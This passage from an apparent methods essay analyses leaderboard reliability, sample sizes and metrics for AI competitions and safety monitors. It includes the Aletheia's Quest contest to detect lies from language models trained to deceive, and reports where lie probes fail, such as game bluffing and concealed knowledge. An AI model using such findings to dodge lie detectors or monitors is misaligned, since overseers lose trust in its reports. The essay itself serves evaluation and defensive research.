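| Adaptive overfitting | Public scores higher, more so for later submissions | Little or none | Teams that tuned the most fall furthest |
| Different data | In either direction | Similar to that of comparable entries | Entries of the same type tend to rise or fall together |

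On 100 examples, these checks can detect only large effects. With twenty entries and an expected correlation of 0.19, noise alone will produce rank correlations from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a negative value isn't surprising. The mean gap is also uncertain, because if all the entries are as similar as A and B, luck can make the average accuracy differ between the 30 public and 70 final transcripts by as much as 0.10 in either direction.

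Baselines reduce this problem because they are scored on the same test sets, so the same luck affects their scores. Subtracting the baselines' gap between public and final scores from the entries' gap cancels that luck. A single baseline is too noisy, leaving the result with a standard error of about 0.06. Five baselines reduce it to 0.03, so overfitting would still have to inflate the public scores by about 0.06 before the comparison could reliably show it.

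A high correlation doesn't prove that the ranking is right, either, since both parts may share labelling mistakes, as BIRD's two sets may.

### SciHal, where the leaders fell back in order

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle competition run by the publisher Elsevier. Entrants had to decide whether the sources cited by an AI research assistant supported its claims. One subtask had three possible labels (supported, contradicted or unverifiable), and the other had eight. The public and final leaderboards each used a different set of 500 claims. Both ranked entries by weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

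| Team | Three labels, public | Three labels, final | Eight labels, public | Eight labels, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaDS.AI x sebis | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| YupengCao | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A.M.P | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Daria Galimzianova | 0.58 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Crivoi Carla | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| JB | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

In the three-label subtask, the top two teams kept their places and the next two swapped. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards is 0.96 across all ten teams in the published tables, mostly because half of the teams were far behind, with public scores of 0.46 or less. The top four were within 0.02 of each other on the public leaderboard, and a score of 0.6 on 500 claims has a standard error of about 0.02, so their order could easily have changed more than it did. The average score rose by about 0.01 on the final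 claims, so there is no sign of overfitting, even with 109 submissions to this subtask.

The eight-label subtask had only 43 submissions but a bigger change at the top. The public leader, YupengCao, ended in a four-way tie at 0.47 and is listed fourth. The scores of the top four public teams fell by 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, in order of public rank, while the fifth team's score rose by 0.03. One would expect this pattern if most of the public differences were luck, whereas overfitting could explain the falls but not the rise.

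The stable three-label ranking doesn't show that these detectors would work on other material. The organisers split the data by claim rather than by question, so entrants had already seen every test question in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may reward memorisation. If it does, the same entries benefit on both leaderboards, so comparing the two can't reveal the problem.

### AssetOpsBench, with eleven scenarios on each side

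*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest for AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. In the planning track, entrants improved the prompt that turns a question into a plan, and in the execution track, they improved the code that carries it out. Everyone used the same language model, Llama 3 70B.

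The public leaderboard scored each entry on 11 scenarios, and the hidden test used 11 others. Entrants never saw either set, but after each submission they learned which public scenarios they had passed on each of six criteria. Each team had up to 50 attempts, and the organisers ran the team's best public submission in each track on the hidden test.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
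| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation | 0.62 or 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues report both planning correlations. The lower one has a p-value of 0.04, which is consistent with a sample of the 11 teams ranked in both tracks. The higher one covers all 20 planning teams.

The execution result is the most striking. The public leader fell from 8 of 11 scenarios to 5, and two teams rose from 5 to 7. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance", but 13 teams are too few to establish that. A 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, and the public leaderboard would be fairly useful if the correlation were +0.5.

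Noise alone could have produced the change of order. An entry that passes about 54% of scenarios has a standard error of 15 points on a set of 11. If the entries' results were as closely related as those of A and B, the part of that error not shared between entries would be about 12 points. Even if the teams' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a wide spread, the expected correlation between the two leaderboards would be only about 0.4, and with 13 teams an observed value of −0.13 would be within the normal range. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the expected correlation would be under 0.2.

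Public and final scores correlate better in the planning track than in the execution track, but planning scores fell by an average of 11.3 points, slightly more than one scenario is worth. Patel and colleagues call this systematic optimism in the public scores. Some of it must come from selection, because the comparison includes only each team's best public submissions. Tuning may also have contributed, since teams submitted more often to the planning track. Execution scores fell by only 1.4 points on the same scenarios, so the hidden scenarios don't seem to have been harder for everyone.

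However, the entry closest to a fixed baseline also scored lower in the hidden test. Four teams had tied for first place in planning on the public leaderboard, with 8 scenarios out of 11. The available code for one of them is equivalent to the organisers' starter template, so it had practically no tuning, and that entry fell to 6 in the hidden test. Another entry, which was heavily tuned and had a prompt 12 times as long, fell only to 7. With only 11 scenarios this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the hidden set was harder for planners in general, or that the template's public score was lucky.

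Comparing the scenarios doesn't settle this. Patel and colleagues say that the hidden scenarios cover unseen types of equipment, but most of the hidden scenarios they list concern the same chillers as the public ones. Some public and hidden scenarios are nearly identical, such as requests for the same machine's events in June 2020 and in the first week of June 2020. Other pairs differ more. In one, the public question is whether a certain forecasting model is supported, and the hidden question is about a different model.

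The official result also depended more on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Within each track, the public score counted for 60%, the hidden score for 30%, and a measure of semantic match for 10%. If public execution scores carried no signal, the ranking gave twice as much weight to noise as to the hidden test.

### SF20K, where the final films were new

The *SF20K* competition tested systems that answer questions about amateur short films. From July to October 2025, teams could submit up to three sets of answers a day for a public test. For the final ranking they had one submission, on films released during the competition, so no model could have seen them in training. Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SF20K Competition 2025*, give both scores for the five teams in the main track:

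| Team | Public accuracy | Public place | Final accuracy | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WXYZ | 49.0 | 3 | 65.7 | 1 |
| sudook | 53.1 | 2 | 65.3 | 2 |
| BASELINE | 40.8 | 5 | 59.8 | 3 |
| R&T | 55.9 | 1 | 58.5 | 4 |
| eg | 46.6 | 4 | 53.5 | 5 |

(BASELINE is the name of a team, not a baseline run by the organisers.)

The rank correlation between the public and final leaderboards is only 0.10. Ghermi and colleagues say that R&T's fall from first to fourth place validates their design against overfitting. But R&T's accuracy rose by 2.6 points, and it lost its lead because the other four rose by 7 to 19 points. Every score went up, so overfitting can't be the main reason for these results. R&T may have overfitted somewhat more than the others, but the scores alone don't show it.

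Two other results count against easier films as the explanation for the general rise. In a separate track for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the four teams with both public and final scores gained only 0.25 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a widely used model, scored 30.7% on the final films when the organisers ran it, whereas R&T had measured 38% to 42% on the public ones. This second comparison is rough because the two set-ups used different numbers of video frames.

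The most likely explanation is that teams in the main track improved their systems before the final submission. If so, the two columns compare different versions of each team's system, and the change of order mainly reflects who improved most. The organisers could have checked this by also running each team's best public version on the final films.

### Aletheia's Quest

*Aletheia's Quest* was a July 2026 competition to detect lies told by language models. Cadenza Labs' competition page, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), announced a prize pool of $50,000 and data from nine independent teams. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it was false, and the organisers inferred the model's beliefs from what it consistently said when it was not under pressure to lie. They ran the competition with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study large models remotely.

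The detectors competed in two tracks. Black-box detectors could use a suspect model's conversation, send further questions to the model, and query a smaller trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect model's internal activations. The suspect models came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and many had extra training that made them lie.

EleutherAI, a research group that led both public leaderboards for most of the month, published a detailed account of the competition. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted entries. The public leaderboards averaged scores over two validation sets, Iris and Notus, for each of the three model families, with up to 400 transcripts in each of the six combinations. Teams could submit every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day.

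Only three teams submitted in the first week. One of them, yy, had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the black-box leaderboard, compared with EleutherAI's 0.71, but the organisers later disqualified that entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. EleutherAI reached 0.87 by the end of the second week, after 26 submissions. In the third week it reached 0.890, while its closest rival, SAIN Groningen, had 0.833.

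After week three, the organisers switched the ranking from balanced accuracy to AUROC. This can change the order of entries even if the data and detectors stay the same, because AUROC ignores the detectors' thresholds. One of the organisers' baselines asked a language model to judge each transcript. On Iris, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.821 but an AUROC of 0.961, so it ranked transcripts well but had a poor threshold. On Notus, its AUROC was 0.556, barely better than guessing.

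Entries therefore had little room to improve on Iris under the new metric. EleutherAI's white-box entry had an average AUROC of 0.987 on Iris and 0.903 on Notus, for a mean of 0.945, so nearly 90% of its remaining room for improvement was on Notus. Because its score was already so close to the maximum, the team stopped pursuing small gains on the public leaderboard. It instead tested its methods on 28 other collections of honest and deceptive answers, since two entries with scores a few thousandths apart could perform very differently on a new kind of lie.

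SAIN overtook it on the last day, after a rapid series of small improvements. The final public scores were roughly 0.97 against 0.945 in the white-box track and 0.95 against 0.926 in the black-box track. If half of the transcripts in each combination were lies, the white-box gap was about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to which transcripts happened to be in the public sets. But that calculation assumes neither team had adjusted its detector to those transcripts, and both had been doing so for weeks. Even with a perfect score on Iris, SAIN would have needed about 0.94 on Notus to reach 0.97. It could have achieved that through a better method, tuning to Notus, or both.

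### The hidden test

The prizes depended on ten other datasets that nobody had seen. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this final test, scores its own lie detectors on eight of the ten datasets, and compares them with the 30 published entries. It reports that the top entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868 on those eight, about 0.10 below the best public white-box score.

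The final datasets had between 154 and 400 transcripts, and some had few lies. One had 26 lies among 172 transcripts, so even a good detector's AUROC on it has a standard error of about 0.04. Averaging over eight datasets reduces this noise a lot. The 95% interval for the paper's main detector was 0.633 to 0.680, so sampling noise is far too small to explain a drop of 0.10.

The kinds of lie had changed, though. According to EleutherAI, most lies in the public test seemed to concern facts that a judge could check from its own knowledge, such as a claim that Fiji is a brand of water and not a country. The final test included models that concealed what they knew about a user's gender, and transcripts from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their roles. No white-box entry scored above 0.610 on the game transcripts.

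Some detectors lost much more than others. EleutherAI tested five *linear probes*, simple classifiers that look for a direction in a model's activations associated with lying. Each one worked well on some data, but on at least one other dataset it gave honest answers higher lie scores than actual lies. The same thing happened to Al Zami and colleagues' main detector on two of the final datasets:

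| | Main detector | Simple probe | Best white-box entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoblast, 400 transcripts | 0.189 | 0.766 | 0.865 |
| Hallucinated citations, 176 transcripts | 0.408 | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Blood on the Clocktower, 400 transcripts | 0.604 | 0.505 | 0.610 |
| Mean over all eight datasets | 0.657 | 0.784 | 0.868 for the top entry |
| Place among the 30 entries | 16 | 5 | 1 |

The simple probe is the closest thing to a fixed baseline across the public and final datasets. It scored 0.784 on the final datasets, enough for fifth place, while the organisers' mean probe, which has a similar recipe, averaged only 0.644 on the public ones. The two probes weren't identical, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, it makes it unlikely that the final test was harder for every kind of detector, and more likely that it suited different ones. A team that chose its method because it worked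 on Iris and Notus would have been at a disadvantage even if the public and final sets had each contained 100,000 transcripts.

The final places are uncertain for the same reason. The main detector's rank interval of 13 to 20 reflects only the choice of transcripts within the eight datasets. To estimate how well it would do on new kinds of lie, we have to treat the datasets themselves as a sample. Its eight scores vary so much that the standard error of their mean is then 0.086, about seven times as large as when only the transcripts are sampled. The simple probe beat it by 0.127, but all of that lead came from Echoblast and the hallucinated citations, so another eight datasets could easily reverse their order.

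The final placements of the two public leaders are less clear. EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced the results. Al Zami and colleagues say that the white-box winner asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript, but they don't name the team. EleutherAI's entry did this as part of a larger method. SAIN's entry used a specially trained model, extensive prompting and a single pass over each transcript, which doesn't rule out the same technique. Readers therefore can't tell from Al Zami and colleagues' description whether SAIN kept the lead it had taken on the last day.

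The scoring itself may also have been faulty. Many of the suspect models were ordinary models with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model lie. The organisers fixed a fault in their starter kit on 22 July, and Al Zami and colleagues say it isn't known whether the official white-box runs loaded the adapters for the Qwen models. If they didn't, the activations would have come from models that hadn't been trained to tell those lies. This would lower the scores of probes but not of black-box judges, which read only the text, and the leaderboard alone couldn't distinguish it from the effect of a difference in the data. Organisers could catch such a fault by running one probe whose correct score they already know.

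## Choosing the size of the test set and the metric

Before writing any examples, organisers can calculate how large a difference a test set of a given size can detect. With 11 scenarios, as in AssetOpsBench, two agents' true pass rates would need to differ by almost 50 percentage points for a paired test to have a good chance of distinguishing them.

### How many examples a difference needs

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Planners usually aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level. Let δ be the smallest accuracy difference worth detecting, and d the share of discordant examples, on which exactly one of the two entries is right. The sample size follows in four steps:

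1. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(d/n). (The exact variance is (d − δ²)/n, but δ² is usually small enough to ignore.)
2. The test detects a difference when the measured one exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. Over repeated test sets, the measured difference scatters around δ in a roughly normal distribution, and 80% of that distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For that point to reach the threshold, δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
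4. Setting δ = 2.80√(d/n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 d/δ².

| Share of discordant examples | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,920 | 980 | 157 | – |
| 0.10 | 7,840 | 1,960 | 314 | 78 |
| 0.15, as for A and B | 11,760 | 2,940 | 470 | 118 |
| 0.25 | 19,600 | 4,900 | 784 | 196 |

(One cell is empty because the difference can't exceed the share of discordant examples.)

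If A's true lead over B is 0.01, confirming it would take about 11,800 transcripts. With 100 transcripts, the organisers can detect a difference of 0.11, but would detect a difference of 0.05 only about a quarter of the time.

The formula works well on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) drew 1,000 test sets of the recommended size for each of three pairs of language models, and McNemar's test detected the difference between the models in 80% to 83% of them. The exact version of the test is slightly more conservative, with a typical power of 76% in simulations where the formula predicted 80%. Kotawala also checked all 40 pairwise comparisons among five models on four public benchmarks. The benchmarks were too small to reliably detect any gap of two points or less, but large enough to detect every gap above five points.

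Miller uses the same reasoning to suggest at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example with a difference of 0.03. HarmBench, the largest of the six safety benchmarks compared earlier, has 510.

When the size of the test set is already fixed, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80√(d/n). *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias in model graders, reports that this is about 4 to 5 points for its own tests with 400 paired items. It also notes that a non-significant result means only that the test found no evidence of an effect of that size, which does not rule out an effect. More papers should report their smallest detectable difference and include this caveat.

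Organisers need a larger test set if they plan to compare many pairs of entries or if the examples are related to each other. Testing all 190 pairs among twenty entries with a Bonferroni correction takes about 2.6 times as many examples, or 1,210 instead of 470 for a difference of 0.05. Organisers can also underestimate the number by using the wrong formula. Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut that multiplies the variance of one entry's score by one minus the correlation. This leaves out the other entry's variance, so it gives 515 examples in a case that needs 1,028.

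Showing that two entries are equally good requires a different formula. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model is within a margin m of the original. For a margin of 0.02 and a typical d of 0.12, Singh's formula gives 1,855 questions. This is too few because the measured difference can be either too high or too low to show equivalence, and the formula accounts for only one of these possibilities. Even if the models are exactly equal, 1,855 questions give only 60% power. Reaching 80% takes n = 8.56 d/m², or about 2,570 questions.

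### Estimating the share of discordant examples

The simplest way to estimate d is to score two entries on a pilot set of, say, 50 examples and count the examples that exactly one entry gets right. If the count is eight, the estimate of d is 0.16, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 500 examples. But the Wilson interval for 8 out of 50 runs from 0.08 to 0.29, so the test set might need from about 260 to 890 examples. It is safer to plan for the upper half of that range.

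The pilot entries should resemble the ones likely to compete for first place, since near-copies disagree less often than unrelated systems. δ should be the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision, not the difference measured in the pilot, which is mostly noise.

Without a pilot, organisers can estimate d by assuming that the entries' errors are independent. For accuracies of 0.86 and 0.85, this gives d = 0.86 × 0.15 + 0.14 × 0.85 = 0.25, which is usually too high because most entries tend to fail on the same examples. Organisers can also use published results to estimate d. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median d was 0.12, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.064 to 0.225. Entries from different teams may well disagree more often.

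When an entry's answers vary between runs, averaging over several runs lowers the variance that d represents. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each model ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Simulating power for F1

F1 has no equally short formula, so it is easier to simulate its power. The simulation needs the confusion counts of both entries and their overlap:

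1. For harmful and harmless transcripts separately, write down the shares on which both entries are right, only the first is, only the second is, and neither is. Start from the pilot and adjust the shares until the two F1 scores differ by the amount to detect.
2. Draw n transcripts at random from those eight outcomes.
3. Run the paired bootstrap and note whether the 95% interval for the F1 difference excludes zero.
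4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The share of intervals that exclude zero is the power.
5. Increase n until the power reaches 80%.

Suppose a rival to A catches 40 of every 50 harmful transcripts and raises 9 false alarms on every 50 harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.808, 0.052 below A's. In every 100 transcripts, only A is right on five harmful and five harmless ones, and only the rival is right on two harmful and three harmless ones. The delta method predicts that the simulation will show a power of about 27% with 100 transcripts and 80% with about 440.

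The software by Hsu and colleagues calculates power for F1 without simulation. But it assumes independent predictions, which would nearly double the recommended test set size for entries as closely related as A and B.

### Sizing against the winner's curse

Organizers can also choose the size of the test set to limit how much the winner's score exceeds its true performance. If the leading entries are equally good, the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues use this to estimate that reducing the excess to ε takes about (c/ε)² tasks, where c is the excess on the present benchmark multiplied by the square root of that benchmark's number of tasks.

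For SWE-bench Verified, they estimate c at 25.1 points:

| Acceptable excess in the winner's score, in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 158 |
| 1 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 2,522 |
| 0.25 | 10,086 |

These figures use a correction of 1.12 points for first place rather than the 0.90 points that Xu and colleagues give for each of the two tied leaders. With 0.90, limiting the excess to one point would take about 405 tasks, so the table is only a rough guide.

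Twenty equally good detectors with correlations of 0.40 have an average winner's excess of 0.054 on 100 transcripts. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,900 transcripts. This estimate assumes the leaders stay tied however large the test set becomes. If one really is better, it will win more often as the test set grows, and the excess will fall faster than estimated.

### What F1 depends on

Increasing the size only helps if the metric measures the right thing. Let r be a detector's recall, f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless transcripts that it flags) and π the share of transcripts that are harmful. Then

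F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f).

The order of two detectors can depend on π alone. Compare A with the earlier cautious detector, which catches 36 of 50 harmful transcripts and raises no false alarms:

| Share of harmful transcripts | A's F1 | Cautious detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| 10% | 0.551 | 0.837 |
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.837 |

Detector A leads only when more than about 42% of transcripts are harmful. An organiser who balances the classes for convenience may therefore give first prize to the detector that would do worse in use. The cautious detector's scores are also uncertain, because zero false alarms on 50 harmless transcripts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. At that rate, its F1 would be 0.64 if 10% of transcripts were harmful and 0.19 if 1% were.

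F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging a transcript. The denominator of F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) equals the number of flagged transcripts plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more transcript, which is harmful with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold on p is half the highest achievable F1. The best threshold is 0.43 for a detector that can reach an F1 of 0.86, and 0.10 for one that can reach only 0.20. An entrant who sets the threshold on training data with a different share of harmful cases will lose points even if the detector ranks every transcript well.

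F1 leaves out true negatives because it comes from document search, where nearly every document is irrelevant and credit for excluding those would dominate the score. Hsu and colleagues defend F1 on similar grounds, citing a study of prenatal screening in which the standard test had high accuracy and a high AUROC but poor recall, because most pregnancies were unaffected. For a safety monitor, however, the number of harmless transcripts matters because it determines how many false alarms people have to read.

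### Metrics for a monitor

| What the organisers want to know | Metric | What limits its precision |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the list of flagged cases, if the share of harmful cases is known and realistic? | F1 | Transcripts that are harmful or flagged |
| How well does the detector separate the classes at its own threshold, whatever their shares? | Balanced accuracy | The smaller class |
| How well does it rank cases before anyone sets a threshold? | AUROC | The smaller class |
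| How many attacks will it catch with a fixed amount of human review? | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Harmful cases for the recall, harmless ones for the threshold |

Balanced accuracy gives the same weight to a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate as to a one-point fall in recall. Among 100,000 transcripts of which 100 are harmful, that rise adds 999 false alarms, while that fall adds one missed attack. Whether these should count equally depends on the attack, but organisers should choose the relative weight deliberately.

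AUROC has a related weakness because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one detector puts 80% of harmful transcripts above every harmless one and scores the other 20% no better than chance. A second detector puts every harmful transcript above 90% of the harmless ones but below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If reviewers can check only 1% of harmless traffic, the first detector catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches none.

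For a monitor with a limited review budget, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore usually the best choice. Measuring it requires far more harmless transcripts than most small test sets contain. With 50 harmless transcripts, a single false alarm is a rate of 2%, so organisers cannot set a threshold for a 1% rate. With 1,000, a detector that raises ten false alarms has a measured rate of 1%, with a confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. Organisers should set the threshold on separate harmless transcripts, because choosing it on the test set will make the detector look better than it is.

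AUROC doesn't solve the problem of small samples either. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives its variance as

[u(1 − u) + (n₁ − 1)(u/(2 − u) − u²) + (n₀ − 1)(2u²/(1 + u) − u²)] / (n₁n₀),

where u is the AUROC, n₁ the number of harmful transcripts and n₀ the number of harmless ones. For u = 0.90 with 50 of each, the standard error is 0.032, so the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. If two such entries have AUROCs with a correlation of 0.40, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.10, hardly better than for accuracy. As André and colleagues point out, formulas of this type assume a particular distribution for the detector's scores, so this one is better for planning than for reporting results.

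### When harmful cases are rare

With 10 harmful and 90 harmless transcripts, the standard error of the same AUROC rises to 0.066. Adding another 900 harmless ones reduces it only to 0.065. Recall doesn't benefit from harmless transcripts at all. If 1% of cases are harmful and the organisers sample at random, a detector that catches 80% of the harmful ones will have these intervals:

| Transcripts sampled | Harmful ones, on average | 95% interval for recall |
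|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

A random sample of 100 would contain no harmful transcripts 37% of the time, which would leave recall undefined.

It is better to collect the two classes separately, with as many harmful cases as the budget allows and a large random sample of ordinary traffic for the harmless ones. The organisers can then report recall and the false-alarm rate, and anyone can put these into the formula above to get F1 for the share of harmful cases they expect. This assumes the collected harmful cases resemble real ones.

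### More precision from the same labels

For two detectors that answer yes or no, the easiest way to reduce labelling is to label only the transcripts on which they disagree, since the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. The organisers could run A and B on 11,800 unlabelled transcripts and have people label only the 1,770 or so that got different answers. These labels aren't enough to calculate either detector's own score or F1, and the transcripts that need labels are often the hardest to label correctly. With many entries, a larger share of transcripts would need labels, because at least two entries will disagree on more of them.

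A pass-or-fail mark discards information about how close an entry came. If a language model answers a multiple-choice question in one token, the evaluator can score the probability it gave to the right answer instead of a single sampled answer. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds. The method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer, and it can reward a model for probabilities that never change its decisions. Making the model always give its most likely answer doesn't reduce the total variance in the same example. It removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the total.

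When a model can score every response but people can check only some, the organisers can use stratified sampling, which means sorting the responses into groups by the model's score and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on fully human-labelled data, revealing only the labels each method selected. They used ten groups and a quarter of the labels. For more than half of the 19 question-answering systems in one dataset, simple random sampling had over twice the squared error of stratified sampling. On three datasets of human preferences, the squared error of simple random sampling was 7% to 62% higher.

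Taking more labels from the groups where the model's predictions look uncertain is riskier. Across the 19 systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the model predicted with near certainty that the answers in its top group were good, so the method cut that group from 25 labels to five, but people approved of only 77% of those answers. Using too many groups can also hurt. With 100 labels on one of the preference datasets, ten groups per task category left most groups with two labels each, and five groups worked better. Liu and colleagues also found that lower error in the individual scores doesn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

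Xu and colleagues' results for LiveBench show how much pooling datasets can help. The corrections for first place range from 1.11 to 3.86 points on the benchmark's three separate parts. On all 318 tasks together, the correction is only 0.12 points and the leader is alone in the first tier. The larger test set explains only part of this, since one model was also clearly ahead on the combined score.

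A model's lead on a pooled benchmark can come from only a few of the subjects. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would be enough to detect that gap if all the questions were independent. Treating the subjects as a sample raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, because the gap was concentrated in particular subjects. Similarly, a detector can rank first on a pooled safety score but be poor at the one kind of attack a user cares about.

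**Harder examples.** Transcripts that every entry gets right don't help distinguish between entries. If half the test set is like this and the organisers replace it with cases like the other half, both d and δ double, so n = 7.84 d/δ² falls by half. Examples that every entry fails are equally useless. Harder questions also don't always produce more disagreement. In Singh's data, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 5% of questions on GPQA, compared with 14% on MMLU, which is easier. If harder cases add only random disagreements, d rises without δ and the test set has to be larger. Choosing harder cases also changes the population that the test set represents. An organiser who keeps the cases that one known detector fails will put that detector, and any built like it, at an unfair disadvantage.

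*Prediction-powered inference*, a family of methods that includes PPI++, uses human labels on a random sample to correct an estimate based on a model's labels for all the cases. The corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight on the model's labels, and a well-chosen weight keeps its variance no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

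Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that if the model has labelled far more cases than people have, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, R² is 0.57 when 25% of attacks succeed, so 100 human labels are equivalent to about 233, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size. When only 1% succeed, R² is 0.07 and the effective sample size is 107, so the method saves few human labels when harmful cases are rare.

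The saving in human labels has to be calculated separately for comparisons, because it depends on how well the grader predicts the difference between two entries. Suppose two defences stop 86% and 85% of attacks and have different outcomes on 15% of them. If the same grader's errors on the two defences are unrelated, it saves 46% of the labels for one defence's score but only 35% for the comparison. With few human labels, the normal approximation behind the intervals also becomes less reliable, and estimating the best weight adds noise.

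The savings from correction and stratification mostly overlap. After sorting responses into ten groups, Liu and colleagues found that the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human labels, which needs no fitted correction or pilot.

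## Awarding prizes and publishing results

Many organisers can't afford the thousands of examples needed to decide a close contest. An organiser with only 100 labelled transcripts still has to award the prize money, but can choose rules that make less of it depend on any single transcript.

### A protocol for 100 labelled examples

1. Publish the metric, the tie rule, the test that defines the tiers and the division of the prizes before the contest opens. Organisers who settle any of these after seeing the scores are also choosing the winner, even if they don't mean to. They then can't replace a bad metric while the contest is running, as the organisers of Aletheia's Quest did after the third week, so they should try it on some baseline detectors first.
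2. Keep all 100 transcripts for the final ranking, and let entrants tune on the training data. Moving 30 transcripts to a public leaderboard raises the standard error of a final paired comparison from 0.039 to 0.046, and the public order would hardly predict the final one anyway. Without a live table, some entrants will probably lose interest.
3. Take one entry from each team and score it once. If a team could enter two equally good versions that differ as much as A and B, and keep the better result, its score would be about 0.015 too high on average. A single attempt is hard on teams with a bug, so let them test their file format on dummy transcripts.
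4. Relabel the transcripts on which the leading entries disagree, and recompute the scores. For A and B this means 15 transcripts, so it costs little.
5. Put an entry in the top tier if no other entry beats it significantly after correction for the number of pairs. This tier can be very large. Among twenty entries like A and B, one would have to trail the leader by about 0.14 to drop out.
6. If there is money for more labels, hold a run-off on fresh transcripts between the entries in the top tier, or the five highest-scoring ones if there are more. Otherwise, the tier shares the prizes for the places it occupies.

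### Dividing the money between A and B

With the bitgrit contest's prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500, a ranking by raw F1 would give A $1,500 and B $1,000. If A had missed one more harmful transcript, they would swap places, and $500 would move from A to B. Under the protocol, A and B are in the same tier and share the first two prizes, so each gets $1,250. If three more entries were in the tier, all five would share the $3,000 and get $600 each.

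Sharing prizes weakens the incentive to improve, but a raw ranking also gives little reward for small improvements. If A's true lead is 0.01, it wins about 60% of the time on a fresh set of 100 transcripts, so its average prize is $1,300, only $50 more than the equal share. A true lead of 0.10 would earn almost $1,500 on average under the raw ranking. Under the tiers it would earn about $1,430, because a paired test would detect the lead 73% of the time.

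The objection is stronger when there are many entries. With twenty, the correction for multiple comparisons is so strict that the test would usually miss even a lead of 0.10. The team with the best detector would then share the prize with most of the field, so a run-off is worth holding.

If two finalists are ranked by accuracy, the organisers need to label only the transcripts on which the two disagree, so 100 new labels are enough for a run-off between A and B on about 670 transcripts. If the true lead is 0.03, the run-off raises the better detector's chance of winning from 78% to 98%. If the lead is 0.01, the chance rises only from 60% to 75%. Teams must submit their final code before the organisers draw the new transcripts, which should have the same mix of cases as the old ones. A run-off scored on F1 needs more labels, as does one with five finalists.

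Prize tiers move the cut-off but don't remove it. With a five-entry tier, a team just inside gets $600 and a team just outside gets nothing. To avoid this, organisers can pay each entry according to its rank probabilities. Entry A leads in nearly 60% of the bootstrap resamples, so it would get about $1,300 and B about $1,200, and a different result on one transcript would shift about $50. But entrants can't check such a payment by hand, and the resamples still reflect any luck A had in the original test set.

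### The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge

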